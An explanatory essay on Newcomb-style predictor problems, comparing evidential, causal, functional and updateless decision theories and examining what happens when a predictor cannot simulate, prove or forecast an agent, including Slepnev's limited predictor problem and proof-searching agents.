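# When the predictor cannot simulate the agent: defaults, precommitment and fair decision problems

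## What is a predictor problem, and how do the main decision theories answer it?

A predictor problem is a choice whose payoffs depend on a prediction of that choice. The predictor, which may be a person or a machine, predicts what an agent will do and sets the rewards accordingly before the agent chooses. These problems have divided decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose among her options, for more than fifty years, because two principles that both seem sound lead to opposite choices.

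The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a reliable predictor has forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left that box empty if it predicted that she would two-box. She knows all of this. The table, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the four possible outcomes.

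| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But if the predictor is nearly always right, almost all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and almost all two-boxers with $1,000.

Both lines of thought have supporters. Martin Gardner received many letters after he described the problem in *Scientific American*, and Nozick reviewed them in 1974 for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the second box, 37 would take both, and the rest suggested some way of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a 2009 survey cited in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision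 Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015). Among 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

### The evidential and causal answers

An agent who follows any of the main theories maximises expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome (measured here in dollars) by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and adds up the results. She then performs the act with the highest total. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains that the theories differ in how they interpret the "if" in "if she performs the act".

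In evidential decision theory (EDT) the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability. The agent chooses the act that has the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r*, whichever choice she makes. The two values are then:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*r*
- Two-boxing: 1,000*r* + 1,001,000(1 − *r*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000*r* is greater than 1,001,000, or *r* is greater than 0.5005. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes.

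Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same cutoff. Nozick pointed out that it assumes the value of money rises in proportion to the amount; someone for whom the first thousand matters far more than later ones would need a more accurate predictor. The cutoff also assumes, for simplicity, that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. EDT recommends one-boxing if the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because the $1,000 she gives up is a thousandth of a million dollars, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough.

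Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. Comparing acts separately within each possible state of the world is safe only when the act has no influence on which state is actual. Causal decision theorists hold that Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change its contents.

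Let *p* be the probability, in her eyes, that the opaque box is full. Since her act cannot affect the contents, *p* has the same value in both calculations:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every *p* from 0 to 1. The two-boxer expects a competent predictor to have followed her argument and left one box empty, which would leave her with about $1,000. She takes both boxes anyway, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not put a million in the other one.

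The case for preferring causes to correlations is more intuitive in a different example. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts both fond of cats and ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and would not give her the parasite, but it would be evidence that she already has it. An EDT agent therefore refrains, which looks superstitious, while a CDT agent pets the kitten. Some refined versions of EDT avoid this verdict in such cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

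### Functional decision theory and its forerunner

Functional decision theorists think an agent should one-box and pet the kitten. They agree with causal decision theorists that a mere correlation should not guide a choice, but they consider more than the choice's causal effects. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever something runs or models it.

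Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336, though neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. A predictor with a good model of the agent is related to her in roughly the same way. So when the FDT agent asks what would happen if her procedure returned "two-box", she assumes that the forecast would change along with her act. At 99% accuracy, the expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

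The EDT agent reached the same figures, and the two agents make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in the kitten case. A parasite does not model anyone's reasoning, so the FDT agent, like a CDT agent, holds the probability of infection constant while she compares her options, and she pets the kitten. Yudkowsky and Soares work through an older case with the same structure, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and their FDT agent smokes.

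The weak point of functional decision theory is that it requires the agent to suppose something impossible. A decision procedure that returns "one-box" does so as a matter of mathematics, but to evaluate two-boxing the agent has to imagine that it returns something else. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that the paper doesn't explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method. This gap matters more when the predictor knows the agent only in outline than when it runs an exact copy, because it is fairly clear what would change if an exact copy returned a different answer.

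*Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong in 2009, proposed a forerunner of FDT that was later named updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that calls *S* at one or more points, and a predictor is a function inside that program that takes *S* as its argument. In choosing *Y*, the agent considers everything that would follow if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*, including what the predictor would then compute. The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not first rule out the possibilities that *X* seems to exclude. The agent one-boxes if it believes that the forecast will match its output often enough.

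### Acts and policies

Dai's proposal depends on the distinction between an act and a policy. An act is what an agent does on a particular occasion, while a policy is a rule that specifies what she does in each situation she might observe. In the original Newcomb's problem, she sees the same thing whether the opaque box is full or empty, so choosing an act is equivalent to choosing a policy.

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she does see both full, the act of two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and the act of one-boxing $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents both take the extra thousand. But if the predictor never errs, an agent whose policy is to one-box when both boxes are full receives $1,000,000,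 while an agent whose policy is to two-box in that case finds the larger box empty and can collect at most $1,000.

A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. As McAllister (2011) describes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping *f* before it looks at any input, and selects the best one, *f\**. When an input *X* arrives, it returns *f\**(*X*). Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, although they use acts in their worked examples for simplicity. Either way, the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million.

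Agents who judge acts one at a time can sometimes get the benefit of a policy through precommitment, which means binding themselves to a later act before they have to choose. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a CDT agent will pay for a contract that penalises her for two-boxing if she can sign it before the predictor makes its forecast.

### Three ways to predict

All the calculations above assume the predictor's accuracy without explaining it. A predictor can achieve that accuracy in broadly three ways.

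One way to predict an agent's choice is to simulate her. A predictor that has the agent's program, and knows what she will observe, can run a copy and see what it does. Everitt and colleagues mention artificial agents as the obvious candidates, because someone else may hold their source code. If the program is deterministic and the copy is exact, the prediction will be right. But the copy has to go through every step that the agent will go through, and the predictor learns nothing definite until the copy reaches a decision. Simulation therefore works only if the agent's reasoning eventually finishes and the copy reaches its decision before the predictor must fill the box.

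A predictor can also examine the agent's program and prove what it will return, without waiting for the agent or a copy of her to finish. Suppose a program counts to a thousand trillion and then takes one box. A simulator must run the whole count, but a proof of a few lines can establish that the count ends and that the program then one-boxes. The calculation for CDT gives an informal example. Two-boxing comes out ahead for every value of *p*, so anyone who knows that an agent follows CDT can infer that she will two-box, without knowing her *p* or retracing her deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a predictor of roughly this kind when they say that it can follow the agents' reasoning and fill the boxes to match. This method works only if a proof exists and the predictor can find it.

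The remaining way to predict an agent is statistical, and most human prediction probably works like this. The predictor looks at the agent's record, or at how people of her type usually behave. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend. Nozick's predictor, in the version that Gardner printed, might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. The predictor can make these forecasts before the agent starts thinking about the problem, so they don't depend on her finishing her reasoning. They are fallible, but the accuracy cutoff of 0.5005 allows for frequent errors.

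The prediction method makes no difference to a CDT agent, who regards the contents of the box as settled however the forecast was made. An EDT agent cares only about how strongly the forecast and her choice are correlated. For an FDT agent, the method can be decisive. A simulation depends on her decision procedure in the way she cares about. A forecast based on her nationality would not, so she would treat it much as she treats the parasite and take both boxes. A forecast based on her past choices is harder to classify, since the same procedure presumably produced them.

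Any of these methods can fail. The copy may still be running when the predictor has to act, the predictor may be unable to find a proof, and the agent may be a stranger with no record and no recognisable type. The opaque box will still be either full or empty, and the agent may know beforehand which it will be. What does the predictor do when all three methods fail, and what should an agent choose if she knows she may be too hard to predict?

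## How can a predictor fail, and what does it do then?

A predictor that cannot simulate an agent may still know what she will choose. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an imaginary predictor called Omicron, the little sister of Omega, the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem. Omicron cannot predict what a person would draw if someone handed her a pen. The drawing might depend on her memories, her mood and the wind on her face, so Omicron would have to model nearly all of her. But Omicron can easily predict whether she will one-box, because that choice depends on a much smaller part of her, the reasoning she uses to compare payoffs.

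Soares adds that his own choice in Newcomb's problem follows from a rule he settled on long ago, but that Omicron might well fail to predict someone who is still torn between decision theories. Her choice may depend on the last argument she heard or some quirk of temperament, so predicting it would require knowing much more about her.

A predictor can also simulate an agent successfully and still predict wrongly. Suppose it has a perfect copy of the agent and plenty of time to run it, but the agent decides by tossing a coin. The copy tosses its own coin, which may land the other way.

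### Agents who randomise

In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin or by letting her choice depend on whether the next object she happens to see is blue. A good enough predictor could foresee the colour of that object, so the rule also covers some agents whose choice the predictor could have worked out.

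Nozick's clause is meant to make randomising unprofitable. If a predictor without it filled the box whenever one-boxing was more likely, an agent could use a quantum device to one-box with a probability of 51%. She would always find the box full and would take the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases, averaging $1,000,490, which is $490 more than an agent who always one-boxes gets. Under the clause, she would find the box empty and average $490.

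Other rules have a similar effect. Suppose the predictor uses a separate random device to fill the box with probability *s*, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. Her expected payoff is then 1,000,000*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*), which rises with *s*, so she does best to one-box for certain. Or suppose the predictor foresees how the agent's coin will land. If she flips a fair coin, she gets $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $500,500.

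### Agents who think for too long

An agent can also defeat a simulation without randomness, by reasoning about the predictor while the predictor reasons about her. *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes such an agent, called Marion. If Marion expects the opaque box to be full, she takes both boxes. If she expects it to be empty, she takes only that box, hoping the predictor foresaw this and filled it.

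Suppose Marion starts by expecting a full box. She plans to take both boxes, but the predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty. So she plans to take only one, but the predictor would have foreseen that too and filled the box, which brings her back to the start. A predictor that simulates her gets stuck in the same loop. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the general case, in which two programs each try to learn what the other will do by running it, and neither ever finishes.

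Marion gains nothing from an endless loop, since an agent who never chooses never opens a box. Slimepriestess therefore adds a rule that Marion one-boxes if her reasoning would otherwise never end. A commenter objected that Marion has no general way to tell an endless loop from a very long one, though she can approximate the rule with a timeout. If the timeout makes her one-box after a million rounds, a predictor that reads her program can work that out. A predictor that has to run her program may have to fill the box before it finishes the million rounds, so whether it can predict her may depend on how much time it has.

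Proof avoids the waiting but does not always produce an answer. Another commenter on the same post imagined a Marion who takes both boxes if she finds a proof that the opaque box is full, and otherwise takes one. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that she will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Suppose both can search without limit and neither can prove anything false. If the predictor found its proof, the box would be full, and Marion could prove this by checking the predictor's work. She would then take both boxes, which contradicts the proof. So no such proof exists, and the predictor leaves the box empty. Marion finds no proof that it is full, so she takes only the empty box and leaves the $1,000 behind, which is the worst of the four possible outcomes for her.

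### Agents who do the opposite

A diagonalising agent computes the prediction about herself and then does the opposite. The name comes from the diagonal arguments of mathematical logic, in which someone assumes a complete method and constructs a case that it must get wrong. Here the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a predictor *P* can take the program of any agent and always returns, after a finite time, either "one-box" or "two-box".
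2. Write an agent *D* whose program contains a copy of *P* and a copy of *D*'s own program. (A standard programming technique makes this kind of self-reference possible.)
3. *D* runs *P* on her own program and waits for the answer.
4. If the answer is "one-box", *D* takes both boxes. If it is "two-box", she takes one.
5. Whichever answer *P* gives about *D* is therefore false, so *P* cannot be right about every agent.

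Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that the diagonal method also works against predictors that are not claimed to be universal. The agent needs to know how the predictor works and have enough computing power to simulate it. A predictor that never issues a prediction that could be false will issue none about this agent.

Giving a probability instead of a definite prediction does not help the predictor much. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent who takes an action if and only if the predictor gives that action a probability below 50%. If the predictor gives a 30% chance that she will one-box, she is certain to one-box, and if it gives 70%, she is certain to two-box.

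The predictor can avoid this problem by answering at random, provided that the agent cannot foresee the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. In their test case, a program asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer misstates that probability. Each consultation is independent, so if a predictor of this kind filled the opaque box, *D* could consult the oracle herself but would learn nothing about the answer the predictor received. She would contradict the predictor only half the time, and her average payoff would be $500,500, the same as that of a coin-tosser whose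 coin the predictor foresees.

*P* may fail to predict *D* even if it understands her completely. Suppose that *P* writes "two-box" whenever it gets stuck. An onlooker who knows this can correctly foresee that *D* will one-box, and *P* may be able to work this out as well. But if *P* changes its answer to "one-box", *D* will take both boxes. Lewis and Richardson (1966) make the same point in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* about a predictor that tries to outwit such an agent by reversing its forecast. The agent contradicts the final forecast, however many times the predictor reverses it.

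Lewis and Richardson were replying to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who had argued that a person determined to avoid prediction could be unpredictable in principle, even without a random device. Scriven tacitly assumed that the predictor could have enough computing time to finish its forecast of the agent while she had enough to duplicate that forecast. But the more calculation one of them does, the more the other has to do to keep up, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept that both could have enough time at once. If the predictor finishes and the agent does not, she never learns what to contradict, and the forecast is right. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess.

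They accept a weaker conclusion, that for any given predictor there could be an agent who defeats it. It doesn't follow that some agent defeats every predictor. To guarantee that, an agent would have to be able to calculate forever. For any given agent, there could also be a predictor with enough computing power to foresee her choice.

This contest over computing time arises only because the agent isn't told the prediction. She has to work it out because the box is opaque, but if the boxes were transparent she could look inside.

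### Does the halting problem rule out Newcomb's problem?

Some readers take arguments like these to show that Newcomb's problem is incoherent. They appeal to the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The proof is similar to the one above. A program applies the supposed decider to itself, then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. These readers argue that a predictor would have to solve the halting problem to know whether an agent's program will ever return "one-box".

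The objection is mistaken because predicting one agent doesn't require being able to predict every agent. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether programs halt, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs halt and what they return. A commenter on *Newcomb's Problem dissolved?* argues that the problem requires only that some rational agents are predictable in some situations, including the one with the boxes. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, the physicists Wolpert and Benford (2010) cite proofs that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, and they agree that this doesn't resolve the paradox.

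A time limit on the agent removes the conflict. Suppose that she gets nothing unless she chooses within an hour, and that her computer can perform *T* steps in that time. If her program is deterministic and the predictor knows what she will observe, it can predict her choice by running the program for *T* steps. If the program hasn't returned "one-box" or "two-box" by then, she has missed the deadline, so the predictor doesn't need to know whether the program would have stopped later.

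The limit also defeats *D* if the predictor is powerful enough to run every program for the full *T* steps before it answers. *D* has to run the predictor to the end before she can contradict it, which takes more than *T* steps, so she runs out of time. But the predictor must be able to do in advance everything the agent could do in an hour. If it has less computing power than that, or gives up early, some agents will still be too slow for it to simulate and others will be able to contradict it. Limited computing power can therefore create a difficulty for Newcomb's problem, although the theorem does not.

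### Four responses to a failed prediction

A predictor that has reached no prediction must still decide what to do with the boxes. It can refuse to play, in which case the agent gets nothing, not even the visible $1,000. It can treat her as a two-boxer and leave the opaque box empty, or treat her as a one-boxer and fill it. Or it can guess, filling the box with probability *q*, independent of her choice. The table shows what an unpredictable agent receives in each case, with expected values in the last row.

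| Response | If she one-boxes | If she two-boxes | Her best result compared with a predictable one-boxer's $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 less |
| Default "two-box" (box empty) | $0 | $1,000 | $999,000 less |
| Default "one-box" (box full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 more |
| Guess "one-box" with probability *q* | $1,000,000*q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 | more only if *q* is above 0.999 |

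Refusing to play is the harshest response, and an outsider may find it hard to detect. A predictor that makes its offer only to people it can predict will build up a perfect record, even if it can predict very few. An agent who sees it succeed a hundred times in a row therefore learns little about whether it could have predicted everyone it passed over. If it makes her the offer, she has some evidence that it can predict her.

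A predictor that defaults to "two-box" when it cannot predict an agent fills the box only if it successfully predicts one-boxing. Nozick's clause applies this default to randomisers. The default gives an agent a strong incentive to be predictable, provided that she would be predicted to one-box. An agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 whether the predictor predicts her choice correctly or makes no prediction.

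Under the default "one-box", the incentive is reversed, and an unpredictable agent gets $1,000 more than a predictable one-boxer. This is the only case in which being unpredictable is certain to beat predictable one-boxing. The default is odd for a predictor that aims to be accurate, because an agent who knows about it has every reason to take both boxes and so prove it wrong. The default "two-box" is correct for an agent who knows about it, because that agent knows the box is empty and will take the $1,000 as well.

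*D* shows that contradicting a predictor isn't valuable in itself. If she treats the default as another prediction to defy, she proves the predictor wrong whether the opaque box is full or empty. When it is full, she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. But when it is empty, she takes it alone and gets nothing, $1,000 less than if she had taken both.

The forum post *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case of pure guessing. Omega picks a program at random from an enormous but finite set, runs it, and fills the box if that program one-boxes. One commenter remarked that this makes Omega "no predictor at all", and argued that for every program in the set, another does the opposite and is just as likely to be picked. On that assumption *q* is one half, and an agent who takes both boxes can expect $501,000. This is far more than a predictable two-boxer gets, but only about half of what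 a predictable one-boxer gets.

### What to choose when the default is certain

If the agent knows that the predictor has failed or is bound to fail, and knows what the predictor does in that case, the main decision theories agree that the agent should two-box. Let *d* be the probability that the opaque box is full: 0 if the default is "two-box", 1 if it is "one-box", and *q* if the predictor guesses. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *d* is.

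A CDT agent takes both boxes, as she did in the original problem. An EDT agent took one box there because her choice was evidence about the contents. Here the probability of a full box is *d* whatever she chooses, so her choice is no longer evidence and she takes both too. Wolpert and Benford also find that two-boxing is best when the prediction and the choice are statistically independent, whatever the probability of each prediction.

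In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent normally one-boxes because the predictor's model of her returns whatever her decision procedure returns. If the model returns nothing, the predictor fills the box according to a default that doesn't depend on her procedure, so she takes both boxes and gets the extra $1,000.

This agreement depends on the default being certain, or very nearly so. Suppose there is a probability *f* that the predictor does reach a prediction after all, that the prediction is then correct, and that *f* does not depend on which option she takes. With the remaining probability, 1 − *f*, the default applies. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the predictor succeeds, because it fills a box that would otherwise be empty, and it gives up the visible $1,000 in every case. The expected advantage is

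1,000,000*f* − 1,000,

which is positive when *f* is greater than 0.001. If the predictor has even a 1% chance of succeeding, EDT recommends one-boxing. So does FDT, provided that the predictor would succeed by modelling her decision procedure. The CDT agent takes both boxes at any value of *f*. An agent therefore needs to be more than 99.9% sure that she has baffled the predictor before the three theories agree.

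The remaining dispute is about whether to be the kind of agent who triggers the default. Once it applies, her choice of boxes changes her payoff by only $1,000. But if the default is "two-box", she would have received $999,000 more as a predictable one-boxer than the most she can get now. A CDT agent therefore has good reason to change her way of thinking before the predictor examines her, if she can, but not afterwards. FDT is harder to apply because it evaluates the output of a decision procedure, and the time a procedure takes is not usually considered part of its output. If one procedure returns "one-box" in a second and another returns it after a year, the box may be full only for the first.

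## What should an agent do when the predictor stops simulating after a fixed time?

In 2012 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev devised the limited predictor problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can lose the million just by thinking for too long. The predictor simulates the agent for *N* steps. If the simulated agent answers in that time, the predictor fills the opaque box only if the answer is to one-box. If the simulated agent is still running after *N* steps, the predictor assumes that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty.

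Slepnev treats both the agent and the world as programs, so the whole problem fits into a few lines:

```
world():
    if simulate(agent, N) is "one-box":
        opaque = 1,000,000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    if agent() is "one-box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1,000
```

The function `simulate` returns the agent's answer if the agent finishes within *N* steps, and "two-box" if it doesn't. The world therefore calls the agent twice, first with a time limit to make the prediction and then without one to make the actual choice. The agent can read this entire program, including *N* and its own code. Its payoff depends on what it returns and on how long it takes:

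| | Finishes within *N* steps | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent does best by returning "one-box" within *N* steps, which a CDT agent never does, however fast it is. If an agent knows it has missed the deadline, it should take both boxes, as it should whenever it is certain that the predictor has used a default.

An onlooker can easily see what the agent should do. Slepnev asks whether a program can work this out for itself from the world's code before the predictor stops simulating it.

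### Agents that search for proofs

An agent can't find out what one-boxing would pay by running the world program, because that program calls the agent, and the two would get stuck in the same kind of loop as Marion and her predictor. Slepnev's agents instead reason about the program in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state and prove facts about programs. For each act *a*, the agent tries to prove a statement of the form "if I return *a*, the payoff is *u*". It then returns the act with the highest *u*.

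In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent to the end, the proofs the agent needs are short. The world calls the same program twice, first to predict the choice and then to make it, so both calls return the same answer. If the answer is "one-box", the opaque box is filled and the agent gets $1,000,000; if it is "two-box", the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, for much the same reason as an FDT agent does.

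But a proof-searching agent can also find valid proofs that mislead it. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if an agent never one-boxes, "if I one-box, the payoff is zero" and "if I one-box, the payoff is a billion dollars" are both true.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how such statements can lead an agent to take $5 when it could take $10. Suppose there were a proof that the agent takes the $5. Then there would also be a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore a proof that "if I take the $10, the payoff is zero". An agent that found this proof before the correct one would compare $5 with nothing and take the $5. If the formal system has enough information about the order in which the agent searches, this reasoning can be carried out within the system, which can then prove "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5,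 then the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take it.

Slepnev's collaborator Vladimir Nesov found a remedy that *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) calls playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether the formal system proves that the agent won't take some act. If so, the agent takes that act immediately. This is the diagonalising agent's trick, applied to proofs instead of a predictor. As long as the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the agent won't one-box, because the agent would then one-box and the proved statement would be false.

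The rule also prevents the system from proving wrong payoffs. Suppose the system proved that one-boxing pays $42. It also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and the payoff can't be both, so it could then prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The system cannot prove that, so it cannot prove the $42 payoff either.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, something equivalent to this rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best act. He has some reservations about the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

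### An agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev first considers an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether any given program will ever stop. To find out whether a statement is provable, the agent asks the oracle about a program that looks for a proof of the statement and stops only when it finds one. That program will stop if and only if a proof exists, so the agent learns the answer without looking for the proof itself.

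This agent needs to ask only ten questions. The limited predictor problem has two acts and four conceivable payoffs ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000), so the agent needs two questions for the chicken rule and eight for the payoffs. Each question has to quote the world program, so if that program is 5,000 symbols long, the ten questions total only about 50,000 symbols. The agent's running time therefore has a modest upper bound, which the formal system can prove.

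If *N* is greater than this bound, the system can also prove that the simulation finishes and returns the agent's real answer. The two calls to the agent then agree, as in the ordinary problem, and the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

The predictor also needs access to the oracle, since its simulation has to reproduce the oracle's answers. Neither the agent nor the predictor could have an oracle in reality, because Turing's theorem implies that no program can do what the oracle does. The agent's success shows that the necessary proofs exist and lead to the right choice, but an ordinary program has to find those proofs itself, and the time it spends looking counts towards *N*.

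### An agent that tries every possible proof

The simplest way to find a proof without an oracle is exhaustive search, in which the agent checks every possible string of symbols, shortest first, to see whether it is a proof the agent can use. Slepnev had hoped to write an agent that would solve the problem for every *N* above some minimum. He found that no minimum is high enough for exhaustive search, because the agent fails whenever *N* is algorithmically random.

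A number is algorithmically random if it has no description much shorter than its own digits. Counting shows that most numbers are random in this sense. There are 2<sup>39</sup> numbers with exactly 40 binary digits, but fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> descriptions shorter than 30 bits, so fewer than one in 500 of those numbers has a description that saves more than ten bits. The number 2<sup>40</sup> is an exception because "2 to the 40th" is a short description, but a typical number of about that size has no description that short.

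Take a random *N* with 40 binary digits, which might be close to 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion. The search then fails as follows:

1. The world program has to specify *N*, which takes about 40 bits.
2. A proof about the payoff has to quote the world program, so it is at least about 40 bits long.
3. There are 2<sup>40</sup> − 1 strings shorter than 40 bits, and no 40-digit binary number is larger than that.
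4. Even if the agent needs only one step to check each string, it has used up its *N* steps before it tries the first string long enough to be the proof.

By then the predictor has stopped and left the opaque box empty, so the agent can get at most $1,000.

The actual search would take far longer, because the proof must also quote the rest of the world program and contain some reasoning. If that adds 1,000 bits, the agent must try about 2<sup>1000</sup> times as many strings. Raising *N* doesn't help, because doubling it gives the agent twice as long but also adds a binary digit to *N*, which doubles the number of strings to try.

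The agent also can't rely on a proof that replays the predictor's simulation, because the proof would be too long. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* estimates the length for a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape. After *t* steps the tape may hold about *t* symbols, so a proof that writes out the tape at every step needs roughly *t*<sup>2</sup> symbols, or a trillion trillion for a simulation of a trillion steps. The agent instead needs a general argument that the simulation will match its choice.

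### What the failure rules out

A program that immediately returns "one-box" gets $1,000,000 whenever *N* is long enough for it to finish, whether or not *N* is random. The negative result therefore doesn't show that winning is impossible, or even difficult, when *N* is random.

That program is not a general decision procedure. If the predictor left the opaque box empty for everybody, the program would still take only that box and get nothing, whereas a proof-searching agent could read the changed code and find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Adding a time limit to the search does not produce a general solution either. An agent that searches for a million steps and one-boxes if it finds nothing will win whenever *N* is comfortably above a million, but only because its programmer guessed the right answer for this problem.

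The negative result rules out a general agent that finds its proofs by blindly trying every string and succeeds for all sufficiently large *N*. A mathematician who wanted to prove something about a program containing a 40-digit number would copy the digits from the program, which takes a few dozen steps, instead of searching for them among a trillion alternatives. She might first prove that the prediction is correct for every *N* above a certain size, and then apply this to the number in front of her. Slepnev's argument leaves open whether an agent could do the same.

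*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that a more selective proof search can produce only valid arguments and still lead the agent to the worse act. This can happen by accident. Suppose the agent is choosing between $5 and $10, and the world program performs a long, irrelevant calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that $10 is available becomes longer because it has to deal with the calculation, while the misleading proof in favour of the $5 stays about the same length. An agent that searches selectively therefore needs some assurance that it won't find the misleading proof first.

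### An agent that allows for its own running time

Exhaustive search does better when *N* is enormous but has a short definition. Consider

*N* = 10^(10^(10^10)),

a 1 followed by so many zeros that nobody could write them all down. The definition takes up only about a dozen symbols, so the world program can be short and so can a proof about it. Even a very wasteful search might finish within *N* steps.

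To prove that the prediction will match its choice, the agent has to show that it will finish before the predictor stops simulating it. But its running time depends on when it finds the proofs, which it doesn't know while it is still looking for them.

Slepnev solves this by including the running time in the supposition. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I return *a*, and my running time is less than *g*(*L*), then the payoff is *u*". *L* is the length of the proof, and *g*(*L*) is an upper limit on how long the agent will run if it finds what it needs at that length. If *g*(*L*) is less than the predictor's time limit *N*, the supposition guarantees that the simulation finishes, and the rest of the proof works as in the ordinary problem. Once the agent has a proof for each act, it completes its checks and stops, so its running time is less than *g*(*L*).

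One reader asked whether the agent has to mention its running time, since any proof with that condition might be easy to convert into one without it. Slepnev conceded that the simpler statement might have a proof, but neither could show that the proof would be short.

The checks come from an earlier agent, described in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. Without an oracle, an agent cannot apply the chicken rule to all possible proofs, so this one applies it only to proofs up to a certain length. If the payoff proofs it has found are at most *L* symbols long, it then searches for a proof of up to 10<sup>*L*</sup> symbols that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act.

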